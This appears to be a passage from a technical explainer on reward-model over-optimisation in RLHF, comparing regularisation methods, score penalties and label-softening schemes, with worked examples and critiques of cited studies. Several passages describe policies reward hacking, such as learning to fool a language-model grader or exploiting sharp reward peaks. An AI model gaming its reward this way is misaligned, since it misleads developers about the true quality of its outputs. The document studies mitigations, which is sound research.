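Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and limit how the policy uses its scores, usually with a KL penalty. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves from the reference model, so it discourages a change towards good answers that the reward model can judge reliably as much as an equally large change towards answers it can't judge reliably. Some developers have stopped using the penalty where simple rules provide the reward, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

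Dai and colleagues use behaviour-supported regularisation, which restricts the policy to answers like those in the reward model's training data. They add a second output to the reward model that predicts how likely each next token would be in that data. During reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the value of each possible token, which is the reward to expect after choosing it. It gives the lowest possible value to tokens that the training data doesn't support and calculates the other values as usual. The policy can therefore move far from its starting point as long as its answers stay similar to those in the training data.

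Under the theory's assumptions, this procedure keeps improving the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens. In the experiments, it prevented over-optimisation better than the alternatives tested. But the experiments also used regularisation on the reward model's hidden states, so they don't show that restraining the policy is enough by itself.

Familiarity doesn't guarantee a correct score either. In the paper's test, the proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about 24% of pairs with supported tokens. If the training data in the example with three answers included the flawed answer, the method would leave its score of 6 unchanged. In the theory, an unsupported token is one with a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the method needs a cutoff in practice.

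**Gradient regularisation.** Ackermann and colleagues argue that a policy often exploits a reward model at a sharp peak, where a small change to an answer makes a large difference to its score. If the true reward changes smoothly, such a peak is probably a mistake. They therefore maximise

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's average score, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours policies whose scores don't change much when their weights change slightly. The algorithm estimates the penalty's effect by taking a small trial step and computing the gradient again.

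Policies trained with this penalty had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT, than policies trained with a KL penalty. It also kept the true reward higher in a mathematics task where another language model graded the solutions. Without the penalty, the gradient suddenly grew at about the time the policy learned to fool the grader, and the true reward collapsed.

The mathematical argument assumes that answers vary continuously, although text is discrete, and it covers only sharp peaks. If a reward model gives high scores to a broad range of apologetic answers, the policy can settle there without a large gradient. Overconfidence that inflates the scores strengthens this penalty relative to the reward, whereas it weakens a KL penalty. Doubling all the scores doubles J but quadruples ‖∇J‖², which has the same effect as doubling γ.

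The same researchers found that periodically resetting the reference model for the KL penalty also led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

**Advantage-sign robustness.** *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on whether each update changes the policy in the right direction. In the kind of reinforcement learning it uses, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The policy becomes more likely to write an answer if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error that flips the sign reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

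Their method asks how much the scalar head would have to change before the sign flipped. The smallest such change has length

c = |A| / ‖h − h_mean‖,

where h is the answer's hidden state and h_mean is the group's average hidden state. The method multiplies the answer's usual update by 1 − ε/c, where ε sets how much error to allow for. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers both have an advantage of 0.5. If the first answer's hidden state is 2 units from the average, c is 0.25 and the update shrinks to 60% of its usual size. If the second is 10 units away, c is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, which reverses the update. The method allows such reversals.

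Inflating all scores by the same factor doesn't affect the multipliers. Doubling the scalar head doubles every value of c, and because the method sets ε from the values of c in each batch, ε doubles too.

The method can't detect every bad score. With a linear head, the advantage is the dot product of the head's weight vector and h − h_mean, so c equals the length of the weight vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between those two vectors. An answer therefore counts as reliable if it differs from the others mainly along the direction that the head rewards. If that direction reflects a bias towards apologies, the method will treat the scores of apologetic answers as reliable.

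In simulated tests on summarisation and instruction-following, the method had the highest win rate, measured by the gold model, in most settings. The comparison included ordinary reinforcement learning, an ensemble of reward models and behaviour-supported regularisation. Ono and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, as Dai and colleagues did on theirs. The method needs only the finished reward model and the policy's current answers, so developers can use it with a reward model whose training data they don't have.

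These three methods change how a policy trains, so they don't help a developer who uses best-of-n. That developer can only draw fewer answers or improve the reward model's ranking.

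## Penalising the scores

A developer can stop a reward model's scores from growing by adding a term to the loss that grows with them, or by using a loss that stops falling once the gap between two scores is wide enough. Of the four methods in the table, the hinge loss replaces the pairwise loss, and the other three add a term to the pairwise loss.

| Restraint | Formula | Gradient for r_w | Gradient for r_l | Cost of scores +5 and −5 |
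|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gap penalty | (λ/2) · Δ² | λΔ | −λΔ | 50λ |
| Centring term | c · (r_w + r_l)² | 2c(r_w + r_l) | 2c(r_w + r_l) | 0 |
| Batch sum-to-zero term | λ · r̄² | λr̄/B | λr̄/B | 0, if the rest of the batch averages zero |
| Hinge loss | max(0, m − Δ) | −1 if Δ < m, otherwise 0 | 1 if Δ < m, otherwise 0 | 0, if m is at most 10 |

Here λ and c are penalty strengths, m is a constant the developer chooses, B is the number of pairs in a batch, and r̄ is the average of the batch's 2B scores. Training moves each score against its gradient. The centring and batch terms have the same gradient for both answers in a pair, so they shift the two scores together and don't directly change the gap between them.

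### The squared gap penalty

With this penalty, the loss on one pair is log(1 + e^−Δ) + (λ/2)Δ², and its slope is

−σ(−Δ) + λΔ.

The first part widens the gap of a correctly ordered pair and the second part narrows it. With λ = 0.1, the slope at a gap of 1 is −0.269 + 0.1 = −0.169, so training still widens the gap. At a gap of 4, it is −0.018 + 0.4 = 0.382, so training narrows the gap. The two parts balance at a gap of about 1.63, and further training leaves the gap there.

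| λ | Gap at which training settles | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 99.5% |

Making λ ten times smaller adds only one to two units to the gap, so a developer just needs to set λ to within a factor of a few of the right value.

The penalty also shrinks gaps that the data support. If many people have judged a pair and 73.1% prefer answer A, a penalty with λ = 0.1 reduces the best gap from 1 to 0.68. If 98.2% prefer A, it reduces the best gap from 4 to 1.56. No single temperature can undo both changes, because the first gap must be multiplied by about 1.5 and the second by about 2.6. If each pair has only one vote and every answer has a separate score, the best gap with the penalty is 1.63 for both pairs.

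When the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, the penalty speeds up the correction. At a gap of −4, it makes the slope about 40% steeper.

All four restraints act directly only on the scores of answers in the training data. They can change a new answer's score only indirectly, through the weights the model uses to score both kinds of answer. The flawed answer in the earlier example could therefore still score 6 if the training pairs contain nothing like it.

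### What the centring and batch terms leave free

Hugging Face credits the centring term to Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who proposed it to train reward models to produce scores with a mean of zero.

To see what the term does, one can describe a pair by its sum, s = r_w + r_l, and its gap, Δ. The loss becomes

log(1 + e^−Δ) + c · s².

The sum and the gap appear in separate parts of the loss, so if training could set each score freely, it would bring the sum to zero and widen the gap exactly as it would without the penalty. With c = 0.01, scores of 101.5 and 100.3 incur a penalty of about 407, while scores of 0.6 and −0.6, which have the same gap of 1.2, incur none. Scores of +5 and −5 also incur no penalty, and their gap of 10 corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.995%.

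This changes if labellers rank three or more answers to a prompt. Suppose the scores are 5, 0 and −5, and the dataset contains all three comparisons. The sums are 5, 0 and −5, so the centring term costs 50c in total and now favours narrower gaps. For a ranking of K answers, the total is

c · [ (K − 2) · Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)² ],

which penalises the size of every score once K is above 2. The centring term would therefore restrain gaps in data like OpenAI's rankings of four to nine answers, but not in the more common datasets where each answer appears in one pair.

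There is little evidence that the term improves a reward model. *BaseReward* (2025), which covers reward models for images as well as text, describes tests with weights from 0 to 0.1. Its default recipe includes no regularisation loss.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the batch sum-to-zero term. It penalises the average of all the scores in a batch instead of the sum for each pair, so it constrains the scores less. If one pair has scores of 11 and 9 and another has −9 and −11, the centring term is 400c for each pair, while the batch term is zero. With a batch of one pair, the two terms differ only by a factor of four.

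### Hinge loss and score normalisation

The hinge loss does limit the gap. It pushes at full strength until the gap reaches m, and then it stops.

With a hinge loss, however, the gap no longer measures how strongly people prefer an answer. If 73.1% of people prefer A, the expected loss has a slope of −0.731 + 0.269 = −0.462 at any gap between −m and m, and a slope of +0.269 beyond m, so it is lowest at m. The same is true if 51% or 99% of people prefer A, so the scores can't provide calibrated probabilities without a further correction.

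Another option is to divide the gap by the size of the two scores:

L = −log σ( (r_w − r_l) / √(r_w² + r_l²) ).

Doubling both scores doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the loss stays the same and training doesn't push the scores to grow. The fraction can never exceed √2, which it reaches when r_l = −r_w. The highest probability the model can give the preferred answer is therefore 80.4%, and scores of 0.05 and −0.05 achieve it just as well as scores of 5 and −5. Because the loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, the model can't learn from it how much better one answer is than another.

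### Length, distance and angle

Hong and colleagues based their batch term on an analysis of how a score gap grows. With a scalar head v and a hidden state h, a score is

r = ‖v‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors and ψ is the angle between them. The gap is

Δ = ‖v‖ · ‖h_w − h_l‖ · cos ψ_Δ,

where ψ_Δ is the angle between v and the difference of the two hidden states. The gap can therefore widen because the head gets longer, because the hidden states move further apart, or because their difference lines up better with the head.

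In the experiments, the head's length stayed at about 1, probably because training was short rather than because of the loss. One epoch of 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps. At the learning rate for the 3-billion-parameter models, those steps can move each weight by at most about 0.0006. A typical weight in the head starts at about 0.02, so it can change by only about 3%. In the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, by contrast, only the head trains, so all the growth has to happen there.

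The distance between the two hidden states, ‖h_w − h_l‖, did grow on average during the epoch. It also varied more between pairs, and a minority moved much further apart than the rest. Hong and colleagues conclude that the main cause of overfitting (which they call over-optimisation) is too much variation in the norms of the hidden states, ‖h‖.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the growth in distance, because two vectors can move apart without changing length. The paper's plots suggest that this is mostly what happened. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the plotted norms range from about 90.7 to 92.8, a difference of roughly 2%. If only the norm changed, a score of 2 would change by 0.04, so most of the variation in scores must come from the angle. For the Qwen model of the same size, the norms range from about 174 to 186, or 7%, which would still change a score of 2 by only 0.14.

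A test by Xie and colleagues is also evidence against variation in norms being the main cause. They added layer normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a standard size, just before the scalar head of a 2-billion-parameter reward model. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 72.25% both with and without it. If variation in norms were the main cause, normalisation should have raised accuracy.

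### Tests on new prompts and new models

Hong and colleagues trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with four random seeds each, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt from a pool of 17 language models. ArmoRM, the gold reward model, labelled two answers per prompt for training. The researchers then tested the reward models on both training prompts and new prompts, pairing each set with answers from the same 17 models and, separately, with answers from four new models.

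For the training prompts with the same 17 models, they measured accuracy on the two answers left out of training. For the other three test sets, which have four answers per prompt, they used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that the reward model and the gold model order the same way minus the share they order differently. A τ of 0.6 therefore means that the two models agree on 80% of pairs.

The comparison included the plain pairwise loss, the batch term with λ = 0.001, the hinge loss and the normalised loss. It also included a loss that makes gaps wider by adding −log σ(r_w) − log σ(−r_l), which pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down separately. For scores of 2 and −2, the pairwise loss pushes each score with a strength of 0.018, and the added terms contribute another 0.119. If wide gaps cause overfitting, this loss should do worse than the plain one. These are the results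 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Loss | Same prompts, same models (accuracy) | New prompts (τ) | New models (τ) | Both new (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 85.0% | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 84.9% | 0.698 | 0.578 | 0.569 |
| Normalised | 82.7% | 0.661 | 0.530 | 0.528 |
| Gap-widening | 84.5% | 0.686 | 0.560 | 0.556 |
| Batch sum-to-zero | 85.4% | 0.720 | 0.599 | 0.611 |

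On new prompts answered by familiar models, the plain model's τ was 0.705, which means about 85% agreement, the same as on the training prompts. Agreement fell to about 79% on answers by unfamiliar models. After a single epoch, then, the reward models hadn't visibly memorised their prompts, but they had learned something about the 17 models' answers that didn't apply to other models. Hong and colleagues recommend collecting training answers from a wide range of models.

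The batch term gave the best result in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test set, but the improvements were small. On the test set where both prompts and models were new, it raised agreement by 1.2 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 1.1 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.7 for the smallest Llama model and less than 0.1 for the smallest Qwen model.

The gap-widening loss did worse than the plain one in all 16 cases, which fits the idea that wide gaps do harm. But besides widening the gap, it labels every preferred answer as good and every rejected answer as bad, even if both are excellent. The hinge loss was slightly better than the plain loss for the Llama models on answers from new models, and worse for the Qwen models. The normalised loss came last in every test. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that the norm of the hidden state carries useful information,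 but normalising also discards information about how much better an answer is, which would also explain the result. The study didn't include a squared gap penalty, which would most directly test whether limiting gaps helps.

The researchers also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against two of the reward models, one trained with the plain loss and one with the batch term, and tracked the gold score over five epochs. With the plain reward model, the gold score levelled off in the second half of training, while with the batch term it kept rising. The policy trained against the plain model also moved far from its starting point before its reward increased much. With the other model, reward rose steadily as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew.

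This difference can't come from the zero point of the scores, because the algorithm, RLOO, used only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the batch term really improved the policy, it must have changed some of these gaps.

### The printed penalty and its gradient

How the batch term could change the gaps is unclear, because the paper's formula for the penalty and its formula for the gradient disagree. The printed penalty is the square of the batch average:

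( (1/2B) · Σ r )².

The penalty's gradient with respect to any one score is r̄/B, which is the same for every answer in the batch. But the paper's equation 28, which gives the gradient with respect to a hidden state, multiplies the head's weight vector by r/B, where r is that answer's own score. The claim that the penalty acts on outliers is based on this formula. The difference is visible in a batch of two pairs, one with scores of 9 and 1 and the other with scores of 2 and −4, where the average score is 2.

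| Score | Gradient of the printed penalty | Gradient according to equation 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 | 1 | −2 |

The printed penalty lowers all four scores equally, which moves the −4 further from zero and leaves the gap of 8 between the first two scores unchanged. Equation 28 lowers the 9 most and raises the −4, so it restrains outliers and narrows gaps.

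Equation 28 is the correct gradient for a different penalty, the average of the squared scores:

(1/2B) · Σ r².

The two penalties differ only in that one averages the squared scores and the other squares the average score. In the published abstract, Hong and colleagues describe the term as "constraining the rewards with abnormally large magnitudes", which fits the average of squares but not the printed formula.

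The printed version does restrain outliers a little when one averages over many random batches. If each pair's midpoint is the average of its two scores, the expected penalty is the square of the overall mean plus

Var(midpoints) / B.

With 128 pairs in a batch, this part is weak, and it affects only pairs whose scores are both high or both low. A pair with scores of +5 and −5 has a midpoint of zero, so this part does not limit the gap between them.

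Even a penalty on the average of the squared scores would restrain them only mildly at λ = 0.001. It would balance the pairwise loss when the gap between a pair's two scores reached about 5.8, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 99.7%. At λ = 0.01, the gap would be about 3.9. Many pairs may not reach either limit within one epoch.

Hong and colleagues' results depend on whether their released code squares each score or only the batch average, so anyone reproducing them should check. Until that is clear, the experiments show that some version of the term helped slightly, but not that it did so by penalising outliers. Developers who want to penalise outliers should use the average of squares or the squared gap penalty, whose gradients have that effect.

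### Results for a larger reward model

Hong and colleagues then used the batch term on a reward model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on RM-Bench. In this benchmark, the more elaborate answer is correct at the easy level and wrong at the hard level.

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
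| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The λ = 0 model is a checkpoint already published by Skywork, the developer of the training data, so it may differ from the others in more than the penalty. The λ = 0.0001 row is a fairer baseline, and it shows almost the same pattern.

As λ increased, accuracy rose by about 8 points on hard pairs and fell by about 6 on easy ones, while the overall score stayed near 70%. The researchers interpret the gain on hard pairs as better detection of subtle differences. Normal pairs are a better test of that because both answers have the same style, and accuracy on them fell by 1.5 points. The simplest explanation is that the reward model relied less on style and so favoured elaborate answers less, which helped on hard pairs, where the elaborate answer is wrong, and hurt on easy pairs, where it is right.

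This can still be valuable, because a policy can exploit a bonus for style. It also suggests that the penalty did more than shift every score equally, which would not change any rankings. A penalty on the average of the squared scores would explain such an effect more easily than the printed penalty on the batch average, but the printed penalty could also affect rankings because it changes weights that all answers share.

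**Effective rank.** To look for overfitting inside the network, the researchers measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. It uses the singular values of the matrix of hidden states, which measure how much the states extend in each direction. If p_j is the jth singular value divided by the sum of all of them, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_j log p_j ).

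Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10. Three with shares of 50%, 25% and 25% give 2.8.

For the plain model, the effective rank was 23.3 on the training data and 33.8 on RM-Bench, an increase of 45%. With the batch term, it was 33.5 and 33.6. Hong and colleagues take the plain model's increase as a sign of overfitting, because its features spanned fewer directions on the training data than on new data. However, the two models had nearly the same effective rank on RM-Bench, so the measure doesn't show that the batch term gave richer features for new answers. Some of the plain model's increase could also come from how Skywork trained it.

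For the final test, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the 8-billion-parameter reward models, using λ = 0.001. They evaluated its answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare answers and corrects the win rate for length.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2,247 |
| Plain reward model | 8.41% | 2,180 |
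| Reward model with the batch term | 9.02% | 1,337 |

The abstract's "7% increase in win rate" is relative. The absolute increase is 0.61 percentage points, or about six extra wins per thousand comparisons, and the results table includes no standard errors. The drop in length is far larger, at 39%, and fits the RM-Bench results, because a reward model that gives less credit for elaborate answers pushes a policy less towards long ones. These results come from λ = 0.001, so they don't show how a policy would behave if trained with the reward model that reached 55.7% on hard pairs, which used λ = 0.01.

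### Correcting for distance instead of size

If the growing distance between hidden states is the problem, a developer can also act on the distance directly. As described earlier, Xie and colleagues found that updates to the scalar head grow with this distance. When they grouped pairs with nearly the same error, the same was true of gradients across the whole network. Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

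w = μ / (‖h_w − h_l‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training treats w as a constant, so the network can't reduce its loss by changing the weight.

If the average distance is 10, a pair at a distance of 2 gets a weight of 5 and a pair at a distance of 40 gets a weight of 0.25. With equal errors, the two pairs then change the head by equal amounts. Without the weights, the second would change it 20 times as much as the first. The correction is only partial because an update's effect on the pair's own gap also depends on distance. A pair four times as far apart as another widens its gap 16 times as fast without NormBT, and still four times as fast with it.

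NormBT improved RewardBench accuracy in all four combinations of two base models and two datasets, by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points on average and by 3.3 to 7.6 points on reasoning. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5% at the hard level and from 59.5% to 60.7% at the normal level, but fell from 84.6% to 83.8% at the easy level. So unlike the batch term, NormBT improved accuracy where style was equal. In best-of-n selection with up to 402 answers per prompt, reward models trained with NormBT also selected answers with higher gold scores than those trained with the plain loss did.

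Without the running average, the mean RewardBench score fell to 67.8%, below the 72.25% of the plain loss, because the scale of the distances changes during training and so changes the effective learning rate.

NormBT redistributes the updates but doesn't limit the scores. The weight is always positive, so the loss still has no finite optimum when the model can rank the data perfectly. The method also gives the most weight to pairs that the network finds hard to tell apart. This helps if one answer contains a subtle error, as in many reasoning problems. But if the two answers are equally good, the label is close to random, and NormBT amplifies the noise. Xie and colleagues make their case for using the method on well-curated data, and it would fit well with filtering out near-ties, as was done for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

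The same study separately tests Hong and colleagues' batch term on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 80,000 pairs. The average on RewardBench was 72.23% with the term and 72.25% without it. Accuracy rose by about one point on safety and fell by one point on reasoning. These results give no sign of a general improvement, but they don't contradict the earlier ones, since a stable average could hide a change in how much style matters, as it did on RM-Bench.

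### When narrow gaps slow the policy down

Penalties that narrow score gaps could slow the policy's learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a policy learns slowly if the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy usually writes. They measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two randomly drawn answers.

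Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the time that reinforcement learning needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. If V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts, the limit is proportional to

V^(−1/3).

Halving all the scores divides V by 4 and so raises this limit by about 59%, if everything else stays the same. The result holds for the true reward as well as the reward model's scores, however accurate the reward model is. A policy could learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranked every answer correctly, if the model gave almost the same score to every answer the policy was likely to produce.

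To test this, the researchers compressed the scores of a gold reward model without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with a reward variance of 0.111. They compared it with ordinary reward models that had variances of 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with the ordinary ones. During the first couple of epochs, one ordinary model even worked better than the gold model, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, the true reward under the ordinary models levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

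A developer can multiply the scores by a constant after training, which undoes any uniform narrowing of the gaps. Razin and colleagues already allowed for this in their experiments by putting all the reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so models that differed only in scale would have had the same variance. Their low-variance model did badly because its scores were close together relative to its overall scale. In preliminary experiments, multiplying the rewards didn't change the trends. They add that scaling also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradients.

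The effect of a penalty after rescaling therefore depends on whether it narrows all gaps in proportion. The centring term and the printed batch term don't directly narrow any gap within a pair. The squared gap penalty narrows wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones. With λ = 0.1, well-supported gaps of 1 and 4 become 0.68 and 1.56, so the wider gap is 2.3 times the narrower one instead of 4 times. After rescaling, narrow gaps take up a larger share of the range. If a policy's own answers usually have narrow gaps between them, the penalty could speed up learning, although none of the studies described here tested this. It could slow learning if it mostly narrowed gaps between answers that the policy often writes.

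Razin and colleagues suggest encouraging larger gaps during reward model training as one way to increase the variance, which is the reverse of a penalty. But in another of their experiments, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model had the highest variance for every policy they tried. It produced the largest rise in its own scores but not a correspondingly large rise in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. Gaps that come from memorised labels also add variance that doesn't help raise the true reward. None of this affects best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

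Another kind of score penalty avoids most of this conflict by narrowing only gaps that should be zero. Two wordings of the same answer should get the same score, so narrowing the gap between them removes no information about quality. *reWordBench* (2025) describes a reward model regularised in this way using paraphrases. On altered test inputs, its accuracy fell less than a standard model's, even when the changes were quite unlike paraphrasing. This didn't hold for safety prompts, which the training data didn't explicitly cover. A language model acting as judge also preferred the outputs obtained with this reward model.

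## Softening the preference labels

The pairwise loss treats each label as certain, which is why the best gap for a pair with a single vote is infinite. A developer who doesn't want to penalise the scores can change the label instead. The loss then includes a target y, the probability that the recorded winner is the better answer:

L = −y · log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) · log σ(−Δ).

When y = 1, this is the ordinary pairwise loss. In general, the slope of the loss in the reward gap Δ is σ(Δ) − y, so for any target y below 1, the loss is lowest at a finite gap, where the predicted probability σ(Δ) equals y.

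### Label smoothing

Label smoothing gives every pair the same target, 1 − ε. The loss is smallest where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, which means

Δ = log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

The best gap is about 2.2 for ε = 0.1, 2.9 for ε = 0.05 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01.

The smoothed loss equals log(1 + e^−Δ) + εΔ, the pairwise loss plus a penalty proportional to the gap. This penalty pushes down on gaps of 3 and 8 equally strongly, with gradient ε, whereas the squared gap penalty pushes harder on the wider one. When the model ranks a pair the wrong way round, the squared gap penalty strengthens the correction but smoothing weakens it, by about 10% at a gap of −4 with ε = 0.1.

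The main weakness of label smoothing is that it gives clear and doubtful pairs the same target. Suppose 98.2% of people prefer A to B, and 55% prefer C to D. The right reward gaps are 4 and 0.2, but if each pair has only one vote, smoothing with ε = 0.1 sets both to 2.2. A larger ε would make the model less overconfident about C and D but more underconfident about A and B.

On average, smoothing changes the loss exactly as flipping a share ε of the labels at random would, so it doesn't remove the noise already in them. If everyone prefers A but labellers click the wrong answer 10% of the time, the reward gap that minimises the loss over many votes is 2.2 without smoothing and 1.5 with ε = 0.1. Unlike real flips, smoothing adds no individual wrong labels for the network to memorise. It also limits how far the network can widen the gap on an existing wrong label before the loss starts to rise.

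Label smoothing has had mixed results. *GRAM* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which outputs its choice as text instead of a score. Standard label smoothing raised its accuracy from 68.4% to 69.1% on one test and from 82.1% to 82.5% on another. The paper's own version, derived as a Bradley-Terry loss with a regularisation term, reached 70.6% and 83.6%. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs. Smoothing raised the larger model's average RewardBench score from 68.2% to 72.1% but lowered the smaller model's from 64.5% to 61.1%.

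### Iterative data smoothing

Iterative data smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose for reward overfitting, gives each comparison its own target and changes it during training. The targets start as the ordinary labels, 1 or 0. Each round then has two steps:

1. Update the weights on the current targets: θ_(t+1) = θ_t − α · ∇L(θ_t, y_t).
2. Move each target part of the way towards the new prediction: y_(t+1) = (1 − β) · y_t + β · σ(Δ_(t+1)).

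Here θ stands for the network's weights, α is the learning rate and β sets how fast the targets move. With a neural network, a round is one epoch.

The table shows two separate pairs with β = 0.5. Labellers compared the first pair 1,000 times and chose answer A 731 times. They compared the second pair once. In each round, the gap changes by 0.004 × the number of comparisons × (the average target − the predicted probability).

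| Round | Gap, 1,000 comparisons | Average target | Gap, 1 comparison | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.731 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.723 | 0.002 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.723 | 0.003 | 0.626 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.723 | 0.0035 | 0.563 |

The frequently compared pair gets close to the true gap of 1 before the average of its targets has changed much. After three rounds, the 731 targets that started at 1 have dropped to 0.76 and the 269 that started at 0 have risen to 0.63. The rarely compared pair's gap grows so slowly that its target approaches 0.5 first, and the gap never exceeds about 0.004. With a fixed label of 1, it would reach about 3.6 after 10,000 rounds and keep growing. In the three-option example, the method would therefore leave option 3 close to its starting score instead of sending it to infinity.

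In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues state that all scores become equal if the method runs to convergence, so it would have to stop before then. But under the two rules above, the gap in the first pair settles at about 0.96, so their claim doesn't follow from those rules. The appendix assumes that when the target for A's wins is y, the target for its losses is 1 − y, but under the second rule both targets move towards the same prediction.

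The researchers first tested iterative data smoothing on bandit problems with 10 and 20 options and only 60 comparisons, using α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. They compared it with ordinary maximum likelihood and with a pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of rarely compared options. Its test loss fell during training until it converged, while the test loss of both alternatives rose. As the researchers loosened the KL limit, the policy trained on the smoothed rewards reached the best possible reward, while the policies trained with the other two methods over-optimised. This is weak evidence, because the researchers used only one random seed and note that the results depend heavily on which comparisons the sample contains.

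The neural-network experiments described earlier used α = 0.00001 and β = 0.7, and trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO against the reward models. For both methods, the reward model was the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the baseline already benefited from early stopping. Even so, the policy trained against the ordinary reward model started to over-optimise within a few thousand steps, while the true reward kept rising with iterative data smoothing. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the reward models differed little in loss and accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly in true reward.

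The experiments don't include ordinary label smoothing, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from updating the targets. The label noise was also random, which is easier to correct than a mistake many labellers share.

### How self-generated labels can entrench a mistake

With β = 0.7, the original label makes up 30% of the target after one epoch, 9% after two and 2.7% after three. In later epochs, the model therefore trains mostly on its own earlier predictions.

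Suppose that after the first epoch the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.27. The new target is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.49, and if the prediction stays the same, the next target is 0.34. If the labeller was wrong, the method has corrected the mistake. But if the labeller preferred a short, correct proof and the model scores a longer, flawed one higher, the method has turned a correct label into a near tie after one epoch and reversed it after two.

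The method can also fail to correct a wrong label that the network learns too quickly. If the reward gap after the first epoch is 3 in favour of the wrong answer, the predicted probability that this answer is preferred is 0.95 and the new target is 0.97, only slightly below the original 1. The method relies on the network learning common patterns before it learns individual labels.

Zhu and colleagues found that it helped to return to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch, because bad targets in one epoch could make the model worse. Choosing that checkpoint requires a validation set with trustworthy labels. They also observed that larger models improved more after the first epoch, possibly because their predictions made better targets.

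### Voting on preference strength

Instead of relying on one model's changing predictions, a developer can train several reward models first and use them to find doubtful labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average of the ten score gaps:

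strength = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_10) / 10.

The data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the preference for a refusal over a reply that gave an address had a strength of 9.16. When another user asked for help with an outdoor running routine, both answers were questions about what the user wanted, and the strength was 0.0027. About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the models on average scored the answer the labeller had rejected higher than the one the labeller had chosen.

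Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set to check whether strength indicates correct labels. The table's last column gives the gap that would match GPT-4's agreement rate if GPT-4 were always right.

| Validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the label | Matching gap |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with the highest strength | 95.6% | 3.1 |
| Strength near zero | 54.4% | 0.2 |
| 500 with the lowest strength | 16.4% | −1.6 |

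Flipping the labels in the last group would raise agreement with GPT-4 to 83.6%. Ordinary smoothing with ε = 0.1 would still give a target of 0.9 to an answer that is probably worse, so it would only reduce the harm from these labels, not correct them. Where preference strength is near zero, a target of about 0.5 makes more sense than flipping.

Training on separate tenths of the data gave similar results. Reward models trained on the 20% of pairs with the lowest strength did worse than chance on the validation set, and flipping the labels on those pairs improved the models. Models trained on the next 20% were about 50% accurate.

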